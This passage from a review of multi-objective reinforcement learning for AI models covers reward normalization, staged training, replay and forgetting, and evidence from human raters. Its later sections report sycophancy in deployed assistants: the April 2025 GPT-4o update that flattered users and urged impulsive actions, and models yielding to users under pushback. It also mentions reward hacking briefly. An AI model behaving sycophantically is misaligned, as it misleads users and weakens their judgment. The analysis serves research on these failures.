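Adding the scores teaches the model to write curt answers. Tripling the preference scores before adding them teaches it to ignore the word limit, although the reward model still ranks the four answers in the same order. The task doesn't determine how large a reward model's scores should be relative to the 1 or 0 a program assigns, so the developer could make this choice without noticing.

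In the last column, the training code applies GRPO's usual rescaling to each kind of reward before adding them. Tripling the preference scores then makes no difference, but the developer still has to choose weights. With equal weights, training favours the better answer of each kind. Doubling the constraint's weight makes training favour the first and third rollouts again, and doubling the preference weight makes it favour the second and fourth.

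### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, turned this idea into a training method. For $n$ rewards with weights $w_k$, the combined advantage of rollout $y_i$ is

$$A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_k\,\frac{r_k(x,y_i)-\text{mean}\big(\{r_k(x,y_j)\}_{j=1}^{G}\big)}{\text{std}\big(\{r_k(x,y_j)\}_{j=1}^{G}\big)}$$

where $r_k$ is the $k$-th reward and the mean and standard deviation are over the group. A second normalization over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. GDPO changes only the advantage, so a developer could in principle use it with GSPO as well as GRPO.

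The argument for GDPO concerns lost information as well as scale. For example, when two rollouts are scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1, and one rollout earns neither, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it twice the advantage for earning both as for earning one.

GDPO cannot learn from a group in which two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every rollout. Any difference between rollouts on one reward is offset by an equal and opposite difference on the other, so the normalized values cancel exactly. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO can learn from groups with tied totals, for instance when three rollouts earn 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, but this is possible only with unequal weights or a third reward.

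The experiments used text-only models and gave GRPO and GDPO the same data, number of steps and settings, so they are among the cleaner comparisons available. In the first, Qwen2.5-Instruct models learned to call software tools from 4,000 examples. The reward for a correct call ran from −3 to 3, and the reward for the format was 0 or 1. These are averages over five training runs:

| Model | Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
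|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

The gains are modest, and the difference in format nearly disappears in the larger model. In the third row, without the division, the model never learned the format. This is a useful warning, since some developers do leave out the division.

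In a coding experiment with three rewards, for passing tests, staying short and avoiding crashes, models trained with the two methods passed about equally many tests. On the CodeContests problems, both passed 65.6%, but the GDPO model produced fewer overlong responses (15.8% versus 19.3%) and fewer crashing programs (2.5% versus 3.9%).

Programs computed every reward in these experiments, so the results don't show how GDPO behaves with a reward model. Suppose a reward model gave preference scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.51 in the lunch example. Separate normalization would stretch the 0.01 gap until it cancelled the constraint reward, and all four advantages would be 0. A difference that may be noise would then offset a broken word limit. Adding the raw scores would avoid this problem.

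Other developers have still adopted GDPO quickly. *APE* (2026) uses it in a system that rewrites prompts for image generators, when a multimodal judge scores several requirements. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a search agent, and still takes a weighted sum of the normalized rewards.

### Making one reward a condition for another

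Reward weights give only coarse control when one objective is much easier than the other. Liu and colleagues trained text-only models on 40,000 competition problems for 500 steps, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The models learned to be brief within about 100 steps, and their accuracy dropped during that time.

To put accuracy first, the researchers lowered the weight on length in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25.

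For GDPO, some arithmetic suggests why. If only one rollout in a group of 16 is too long, its length advantage is −3.87. If that rollout is also correct, as is half the group, its correctness advantage is +1. With a length weight of 0.5, its total advantage is about −0.94, so training still discourages a correct answer for its length. With a weight of 0.25, the total is almost zero.

The alternative is to give the length reward only when the answer is right. These results are for the 7B model, and each trained version used the same data and number of steps. AMC is an easier set of competition problems.

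| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME too long | AMC accuracy | AMC too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 82.9% | 57.2% |
| GRPO, rewards added | 50.2% | 2.1% | 83.8% | 0.6% |
| GDPO, rewards added | 53.1% | 0.2% | 84.0% | 0.3% |
| GRPO, length conditional | 53.3% | 29.2% | 82.9% | 8.6% |
| GDPO, length conditional | 57.7% | 12.3% | 85.9% | 3.8% |

With the condition and GDPO together, the model scored slightly higher on AIME than before training and wrote far fewer overlong responses. Lowering the weight on length also had a steadier effect with this combination. The individual AIME differences deserve some caution, because with 16 attempts at 30 problems, the difference between two models has a standard error of up to about 3 points. In the 1.5B model, GDPO's lead over GRPO with added rewards was larger, at 6.3 points.

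In alignment RL, the choice of which objective depends on the other can change which rollouts score highest. If the preference score counts only when the lunch answer keeps to 20 words, the combined rewards are 1.2, 0, 1.3 and 0, and the first and third rollouts score highest at any scale. If the constraint counts only when the preference score is at least 0.5, the rewards are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, and the second and fourth score highest.

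Liu and colleagues recommend making the easier reward depend on the harder one. Meeting a word limit is usually easier than writing a good answer, so under their rule a response would be rewarded for meeting the limit only if it was also good. But a user who sets a limit because the text has to fit on a label would want quality rewarded only if the response meets the limit. Pyatkin and colleagues' text-only experiment came close to this, since it rewarded quality only if the response met at least one constraint.

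### Training the objectives together

The conflict described so far occurs within a single response. Developers can avoid some of it by giving each prompt only one kind of reward, but the objectives still conflict across prompts because every update changes the same weights.

The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Xiaomi trained its multimodal model MiMo-VL-7B using a router that sent each rollout to the scorer for its task. Programs scored mathematics, counting, and locating things in images or videos, while one of two reward models scored responses to open-ended questions. All rewards ran from 0 to 1, but GRPO also normalizes rewards within each prompt's group, so the scale of a reward matters much less here than the share of prompts that use it.

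Of the 49 scores in the two main results tables, 34 rose after this stage, 3 stayed the same and 12 fell. MathVerse went from 67.1 to 71.5, and Charades-STA, a test of finding moments in a video, went from 38.5 to 50.0. Nearly all the drops were about a point or less, but Video-MMMU, which tests learning from instructional videos, fell from 53.1 to 43.3. On Xiaomi's own set of user prompts, the model gained over 22 Elo points, with GPT-4o as the judge.

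Xiaomi still found that mixed training could not easily match separate training on each task. It suspects response length is the cause, because mathematics problems pushed the model towards longer reasoning while counting and locating objects pushed it towards shorter reasoning. Other possible causes it mentions are differences in difficulty and reward hacking. Xiaomi gives no scores for the separately trained models, so the size of the gap is unknown. It is also unknown whether those models had the same amount of training per task.

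*Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures conflict between abilities more directly. At each checkpoint of a mixed run on a multimodal model, the researchers estimated the weight change that would most help each ability, then compared each pair of changes using cosine similarity. A value of 1 means the two changes have the same direction, and a negative value means that helping one ability tends to hurt the other. Negative values appeared repeatedly. This is good evidence that the conflict exists, though it measures the direction of small steps and not how much performance the model finally loses.

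### Training them in sequence, with preferences first

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained text-only models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on one type of task at a time:

1. Preference rewards from a 72-billion-parameter reward model.
2. Checkable instructions.
3. Mathematics.
4. Programming.
5. Repairing software.

The reasons for training in separate stages are partly practical. A program can check a mathematics answer almost instantly but may need much longer to test code, so a mixed batch has to wait for its slowest rewards. Separate stages also let developers choose a suitable response length and learning rate for each.

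The order is more surprising. Kuaishou and DeepSeek-AI put their main preference training after reasoning, and the usual reason for doing so is that the last stage should shape what users see. Wang and colleagues instead use preference training to prepare the model for reasoning. Their preference training made responses less wordy and repetitive, which left more of the token limit for useful work. They report better scores on mathematics and code after this stage, even though its prompts included neither.

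They had left such prompts out deliberately. In an early run that kept the mathematics prompts, the AIME 2025 score fell by 2%, presumably because the reward model grades mathematics less accurately than a program does. Putting the stage first may also help because later stages with reliable rewards can repair some of the harm from an exploitable reward. DeepSeek-AI had no such later stage and kept its preference training short.

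Preference training harmed instruction following, and IFEval was the one clear exception to the improvements after the first stage. Wang and colleagues blame overlap between the training prompts and IFEval's, along with a reward model that gives higher scores to qualities that conflict with strict constraints. The second stage addressed this. The table compares the 8B model after supervised fine-tuning with the finished model.

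| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 70.0 | 87.9 |
| IFEval | 70.8 | 90.2 |
| IFBench | 21.2 | 40.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 71.1 |

The finished model's IFEval and IFBench scores come from whichever mode did better, which slightly overstates the gain. Even so, the model scored 90.2 on IFEval after three consecutive stages of mathematics and code training, so it can't have lost much of its ability to follow instructions. The 14B model, which always reasons before answering, scored 81.9.

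Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the models forgot so little. First, the model writes its own training responses in reinforcement learning, so old behaviors keep appearing and persist as long as they don't lower the reward, whereas in supervised fine-tuning a new dataset replaces the old examples. Second, the rewards of different stages overlap, because clear and accurate answers help in all of them. They expect forgetting where rewards clash sharply on similar prompts, such as when a reward for brevity is followed by one for detailed steps. Alignment RL fits this description well when a user asks for a ten-word answer and the reward model scores longer answers higher.

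These results show that a sequence with preferences first can work, but not that it beats the usual sequence or mixed training, because the comparison is with earlier checkpoints of the same model, which had less training. A fair test would use the same prompts, number of rollouts and starting model for every order. The sequence also involves some mixing, since half of each batch in the 8B model's preference stage was in thinking mode and half in non-thinking mode.

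NVIDIA's multimodal *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* also combines the two approaches. Image RL has its own stage, and the omni-modal stage that follows reuses the image prompts and their checking programs alongside video and audio, so the model keeps training on the earlier skill while it learns the new ones.

### Forgetting and replay

Reusing earlier material in this way is called replay. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested it on multimodal models in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*. They first compared public reasoning models with the models they were built from, and found that most of the reasoning models were worse at perception and at handling distorted images. MiMo-VL-7B changed little, which the researchers think may be due to its mixed training.

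They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 500 steps in several ways. One version saw only reasoning problems. Others also saw tasks on locating objects and reading text, some of which used supervised learning. Their own method, RECAP, adjusts the weight of each objective during training:

$$\lambda_k=\frac{K\,e^{(c_k+i_k)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{(c_j+i_j)/T}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of objectives, $c_k$ is the recent average loss on objective $k$ divided by its earlier average, $i_k$ measures how much that loss fluctuates, and $T$ controls how strongly the weights respond. The aim is to put less weight on objectives the model has already mastered, such as using the right format, which it learned within about 50 steps.

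| Training | LISA (marking out objects) | OCRBench v2 | MathVerse | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.13 | 39.49 | 26.29 | 9.54 |
| Reasoning only | 57.58 | 38.55 | 40.74 | 24.87 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.18 | 38.06 | 36.07 | 22.13 |
| Replay, equal weights, with a drift penalty | 65.08 | 39.56 | 33.98 | 18.42 |
| RECAP | 67.24 | 39.72 | 40.83 | 25.11 |

Reasoning training clearly damaged the model's ability to mark out objects, and replay prevented this. But the forgetting was narrower than the paper's title suggests. Only two of the nine benchmark scores fell after reasoning-only training, and the score on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their photos, rose from 50.82 to 62.45.

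Replay with equal weights also lost about 4.7 points on MathVerse. Every version had the same number of training steps, so replay left less time for reasoning, which may explain the loss.

RECAP recovered it. The comparison of RECAP with equal-weight replay is the best controlled one here, since the two runs used the same data sampling and settings and differed only in how they weighted the objectives. The adjustment to the weights is surprisingly small, though.

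With the default $T$ of 5, an objective with a combined signal of 1.3 gets only about 6% more weight than one with a signal of 1.0, and those are roughly the values that Phan and colleagues report for accuracy and format after 100 steps. Either the weights moved much further early in training, or variation between runs explains part of the gain. (Their explanation of $c_k$ also conflicts with the formula, under which a falling loss gives a value below 1 and therefore less weight.)

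In a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Phan and colleagues compared RECAP with MoDoMoDo, a method that trains extra models to find the best fixed mixture of data. RECAP scored 71.59 on ScienceQA against MoDoMoDo's 65.74, and the two tied on ChartQA.

The researchers also saw the conflict over length that Xiaomi describes. When they rewarded written reasoning on every task, the model soon stopped reasoning about where objects were, so they limited that reward to problems that benefit from reasoning. They did not test preference rewards, so it is still a guess that replay would protect a pleasant style as well as it protects perception.

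Another easy form of protection is to keep problems that developers usually discard. In *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the multimodal Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without the questions it already answered correctly every time. These questions produce no advantages, but the penalty for drifting from the original model still applies to them. Keeping them raised the average over five benchmarks from 52.8 to 55.1. Removing the drift penalty lowered the average to 52.9, and the training reward collapsed after about 300 steps. Wang and colleagues trained without the penalty but made only one update per batch of rollouts, which may have kept their training stable.

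### Mixing, merging and distilling

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a multimodal model could combine the strengths of supervised fine-tuning on long solutions and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning helped most on hard problems but made responses more than ten times as long and hurt performance on easy ones. Reinforcement learning gave steadier gains with short responses. The researchers tried five combinations:

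- Two-stage: fine-tuning first, then reinforcement learning.
- Interleaved: fine-tuning on questions the model always fails, reinforcement learning on the rest.
- Progressive: the model starts hard questions from part of a given solution, and that part shrinks over time.
- Data mixing: a new round of fine-tuning on responses from both sources.
- Merging: a weighted average of the two trained models' weights, with a quarter from the fine-tuned one.

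| Training | MathVision | MMStar | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 63.2 | 50.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 29.7 | 60.8 | 51.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 29.0 | 66.5 | 55.1 |
| Two-stage | 29.3 | 60.9 | 51.4 |
| Interleaved | 29.2 | 64.3 | 53.6 |
| Progressive | 29.8 | 65.9 | 54.9 |
| Data mixing | 29.2 | 62.7 | 54.0 |
| Merging | 29.6 | 66.2 | 54.3 |

No combination beat reinforcement learning alone on average. Most scored between fine-tuning alone and reinforcement learning alone, keeping only part of each method's strength. All the methods used the same questions but different amounts of computation. The two-stage model was trained more than either single-method model and still did no better than fine-tuning alone, so too little computation doesn't explain its result.

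The study combined two ways of teaching reasoning, rather than reasoning training with preference training, and used a single set of solutions. Many developers do succeed with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, including Kuaishou, which also merged specialist copies of Keye-VL-1.5. Merging probably works better when the copies started from the same model and still write in a similar style. The models that Chen and colleagues merged wrote responses of very different lengths, and one of the three merging methods they tried failed badly.

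Distillation is the newer way to combine specialists. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a response and a teacher model provides the probability it assigns to each token. A developer can train one specialist per task and use each as the teacher on prompts from its task. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* measures conflicts in mixed training and applies this method to multimodal models in response.

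*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) includes a derivation of why distillation might reduce such conflicts. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the directions in which reinforcement learning would move the weights for tasks A and B. If distillation moves them by $\eta_A g_A$ and $\eta_B g_B$ plus small remainders, then the interference between the tasks is

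$$\langle \eta_A g_A,\;\eta_B g_B\rangle=\eta_A\eta_B\,\langle g_A,g_B\rangle$$

plus terms that depend on the remainders. With both factors at 0.5, the interference is a quarter of its former size.

Distillation reduces interference in this derivation, but it also takes smaller steps towards each task's own goal, and the angle between the two directions stays the same. Lowering the learning rate in mixed reinforcement learning would reduce interference too. Any reduction in conflict relative to progress has to come from the remainders, for which the derivation gives only an upper limit. The paper presents the derivation as a possible explanation. Testing it would take specialists, a distilled student and a mixed-training model that all had the same prompts, with the specialists' training counted in the student's budget.

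## Human ratings and experience with deployed assistants

Developers use alignment RL to improve assistants for the people who use them, but programs and judge models produced nearly all the scores so far. Evidence from people is scarcer and less controlled, and comes from paid raters, trials with real users, and complaints after release.

### Keye's video ratings

The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* includes an internal test with 200 questions about videos. Three annotators scored the answers from 1 to 5, overall and on five qualities. The Keye team compares the model with two other multimodal models, Keye-VL-Preview and MiMo-VL-7B.

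| Quality | Keye-VL-1.5 | Change from preview | MiMo-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.73 | +0.57 | 3.54 |
| Completeness | 4.62 | +0.25 | 4.63 |
| Relevance | 4.85 | +0.11 | 4.93 |
| Fluency | 4.59 | −0.24 | 4.82 |
| Creativity | 3.64 | −0.26 | 3.79 |
| Overall | 3.53 | +0.51 | 3.40 |

Averaging the five quality scores would give 4.29 for Keye-VL-1.5 and 4.34 for MiMo-VL-7B, the reverse of their order by overall score. The annotators apparently cared most about correctness when they judged an answer as a whole.

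The lower scores for fluency and creativity may reflect a trade-off in which answers became more accurate and complete but less pleasant to read. These differences are probably not due to chance. If scores for individual answers have a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of a difference over 200 questions is about 0.1. But the paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed, or whether they knew which model wrote each answer.

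On the 29 creative tasks, the overall score rose by 0.11 even though the creativity rating fell across the whole test. An answer to a creative task can improve in other ways, such as by describing the video correctly. With so few tasks, a change of 0.11 could also easily be due to chance.

These ratings don't isolate the effect of alignment RL, because the whole model changed between the two versions, including its video encoding and reasoning training. The biggest gain, 1.00 on reasoning questions, could easily come from those other changes. Alignment RL may have prevented a larger drop in fluency, since it rewarded style, or its many constraints may have made the writing stiffer.

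### MindGPT-4ov and its users

*MindGPT-4ov* (December 2025) describes how the Chinese carmaker Li Auto trained a multimodal model for deployment. The company started from Qwen3-VL and applied supervised fine-tuning, reasoning RL with GSPO, and then preference optimization on stored pairs.

Two rewards in the reasoning stage concern the user's experience. One penalises responses that approach the maximum length. If the maximum were 4,000 tokens and the penalty began at 3,000, a response of 3,500 tokens would lose 0.5 and one of 4,000 would lose 1. The other, which the team uses later in the stage, multiplies a response's score by a measure of how much its meaning differs from that of the other rollouts, which discourages the model from giving everyone the same stock answer.

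The preference data covers length, fluency, politeness and compliance with a particular field's requirements. The team also removed the images from some questions to train the model not to describe missing images.

Li Auto claims that its assistant offers a better user experience than Qwen3-VL, but it reports no user ratings or trials. The sentence in the introduction that should give an example breaks off after "such as". The evidence consists of selected examples, more varied answers on the NoveltyBench benchmark, and shorter responses on MathVista. The larger, 30-billion-parameter model also scored 83.3 on MathVista, compared with 80.1 for Qwen3-VL. Short, accurate answers to mathematics problems are a good sign, but they don't show whether a driver would prefer this assistant.

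On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 84.5 against 80.0 for Qwen3-VL, but the larger version scored 84.7 against 85.8. Li Auto ran its general benchmarks on an open version trained without commercial data, so these scores may not apply to the model its customers use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was a multimodal model that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and gave a short explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then a longer one on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

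OpenAI was already training the model with several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

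Before release, the model did well on most offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release specifically measured flattery.

Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. According to Interconnects, an AI newsletter, checks like OpenAI's produce hundreds of signals before a release. OpenAI therefore had to weigh the testers' vague misgivings against much encouraging data, and released the update.

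The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI's trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of feedback, so a model that had learned to earn approval should do well on the test.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that the model was not behaving as it should. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

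The evidence for the flattery is much stronger than the evidence for its cause. OpenAI first attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second explanation, OpenAI attributed it to several changes and called this an "early assessment". Neither explanation reports a training run without the thumbs reward, which would directly test that reward's effect.

GPT-4o was not a reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists it as the predecessor of GPT-5's fast model, separately from the models that reason before answering. The case is therefore evidence about preference rewards in a deployed multimodal assistant, but not about whether those rewards should come before or after reasoning RL.

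### Why a user trial can favour flattery

People don't always like the response that is better for them. In a University of Michigan experiment, 482 adults made a choice in a hypothetical dilemma, such as whether to forgive a cheating partner, and then read an AI response that supported or challenged their reasoning. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you* reports that support made them more confident, while a challenge didn't significantly reduce their confidence but made them less interested in using AI for similar conversations. The model would score lower for this in an A/B test that tracks usage, even if the challenge was justified.

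In another experiment, by Hall and Hart, 438 people discussed a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default behaviour. Lee (2026) describes the results in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean blog post. People enjoyed the agreeing chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. The default model's effects were close to those of the agreeing chatbot.

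An assistant's flattery can also harm people other than the user. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises a study in *Science* with 2,405 participants. After one conversation with a flattering AI, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, but they trusted the AI more. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%.

These experiments concern written advice about personal problems. They don't show whether people like agreement as much when they ask about a chart or a receipt, where a wrong answer is easier to spot. They also don't show how the default chatbot became agreeable, because they compared finished chatbots. Preference rewards are a plausible cause, given the known biases of reward models.

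### Assistants since GPT-4o

OpenAI trained GPT-5, a family of multimodal models released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. It scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. On an offline test where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

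The A/B result is more convincing than the offline one because it comes from real conversations. But it compares whole models, so it can't isolate the effect of the new reward. The large improvement in the fast model suggests that a developer can reduce flattery without making the assistant reason at length.

Surge AI, a company that runs human evaluations, describes complaints from users that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic while GPT-4o was more personable. OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* emphasises how strongly people can bond with a model. The complaints therefore mix dislike of GPT-5 with unhappiness at losing a familiar assistant, and they don't show how many users felt either way.

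Expert testers and automated scores disagreed again in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.7, a multimodal model. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that expert testers found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". In the receipt example, this could mean reading the total correctly as €41.40, then giving in when the user insists that it is €31.40. On an automated audit, however, the model scored about the same as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

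The audit combines how often a fault occurs with how serious it is, so frequent mild flattery and rare severe flattery can receive the same score. It might also give too little weight to long arguments in which a user keeps objecting. The testers' finding is a warning about a particular weakness, but it doesn't measure how common that weakness is.

The same behaviour can also look very different depending on the test questions. In the *Science* study, 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percentage points more often than people did. On about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters had judged the author to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time.

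*Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a November 2026 news report from the Bulgarian outlet БНТ Новини, describes a German study that used 192 questions about manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour. Chatbots objected in nine out of ten cases, but agreement was more of a problem in morally grey areas, such as white lies to a partner. The models in the study were at least a year old, and each test had only one question and one answer. According to the report, Google's newest Gemini model still misses the company's own target for sycophancy.

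A single sycophancy score may also combine separate behaviours. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes a 2026 study of language models that found distinct internal representations for flattery, sycophantic agreement and justified agreement. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each one with little effect on the others. If this also holds for multimodal assistants, developers could train a model to stop giving in to false claims without teaching it to disagree when the user is right.

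Public evidence about instruction following in these assistants is less detailed. OpenAI says it improved instruction following in GPT-5, but also reports that the fast model did worse on tests of whether it follows developers' instructions over a malicious user's. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that Anthropic lists failure to follow instructions among the ways that model falls short of a human researcher. Anthropic's examples show that such failures still happen, but not how often. Response length gets even less attention in these accounts, although it is much easier to measure than flattery.

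None of this evidence shows which training stage caused a fault in a current assistant. OpenAI discloses that it used a sycophancy reward for GPT-5, but it does not disclose the reward's weight or the order of the training stages. If a model ignores an instruction, reasoning RL might have removed its ability to follow such instructions, or the model might never have learned to follow them.

### What each kind of evidence can detect

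Paid raters can catch mistakes that users miss. If an assistant misreads the total on a receipt, a user who trusts it may split the wrong amount and give the response a thumbs-up. A rater with the correct total would mark it down. Raters can also judge qualities such as correctness and fluency separately, as Keye's annotators did. But they see only a limited set of questions and aren't affected by the advice.

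A small set can easily miss a rare fault. If an assistant dangerously encourages a user in one conversation out of 500, the chance of seeing this at least once in 200 independent conversations is

$$1-0.998^{200}\approx 33\%$$

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. If each had one conversation a week, a million people would encounter the fault every week.

A user trial covers far more conversations and includes requests that test designers might not think of. It can show that people prefer one version or use it more, but not whether they are right to prefer it. A short trial also misses effects that take weeks to appear, such as growing reliance on an assistant that always agrees.

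Complaints can reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because people who are content or haven't noticed the problem have little reason to write. Flattery is especially easy to miss, since the *Science* study found that people trusted the flattering AI more.

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It later announced plans to test specifically for sycophancy and to offer an early trial to users willing to give direct feedback. OpenAI also committed to blocking releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.
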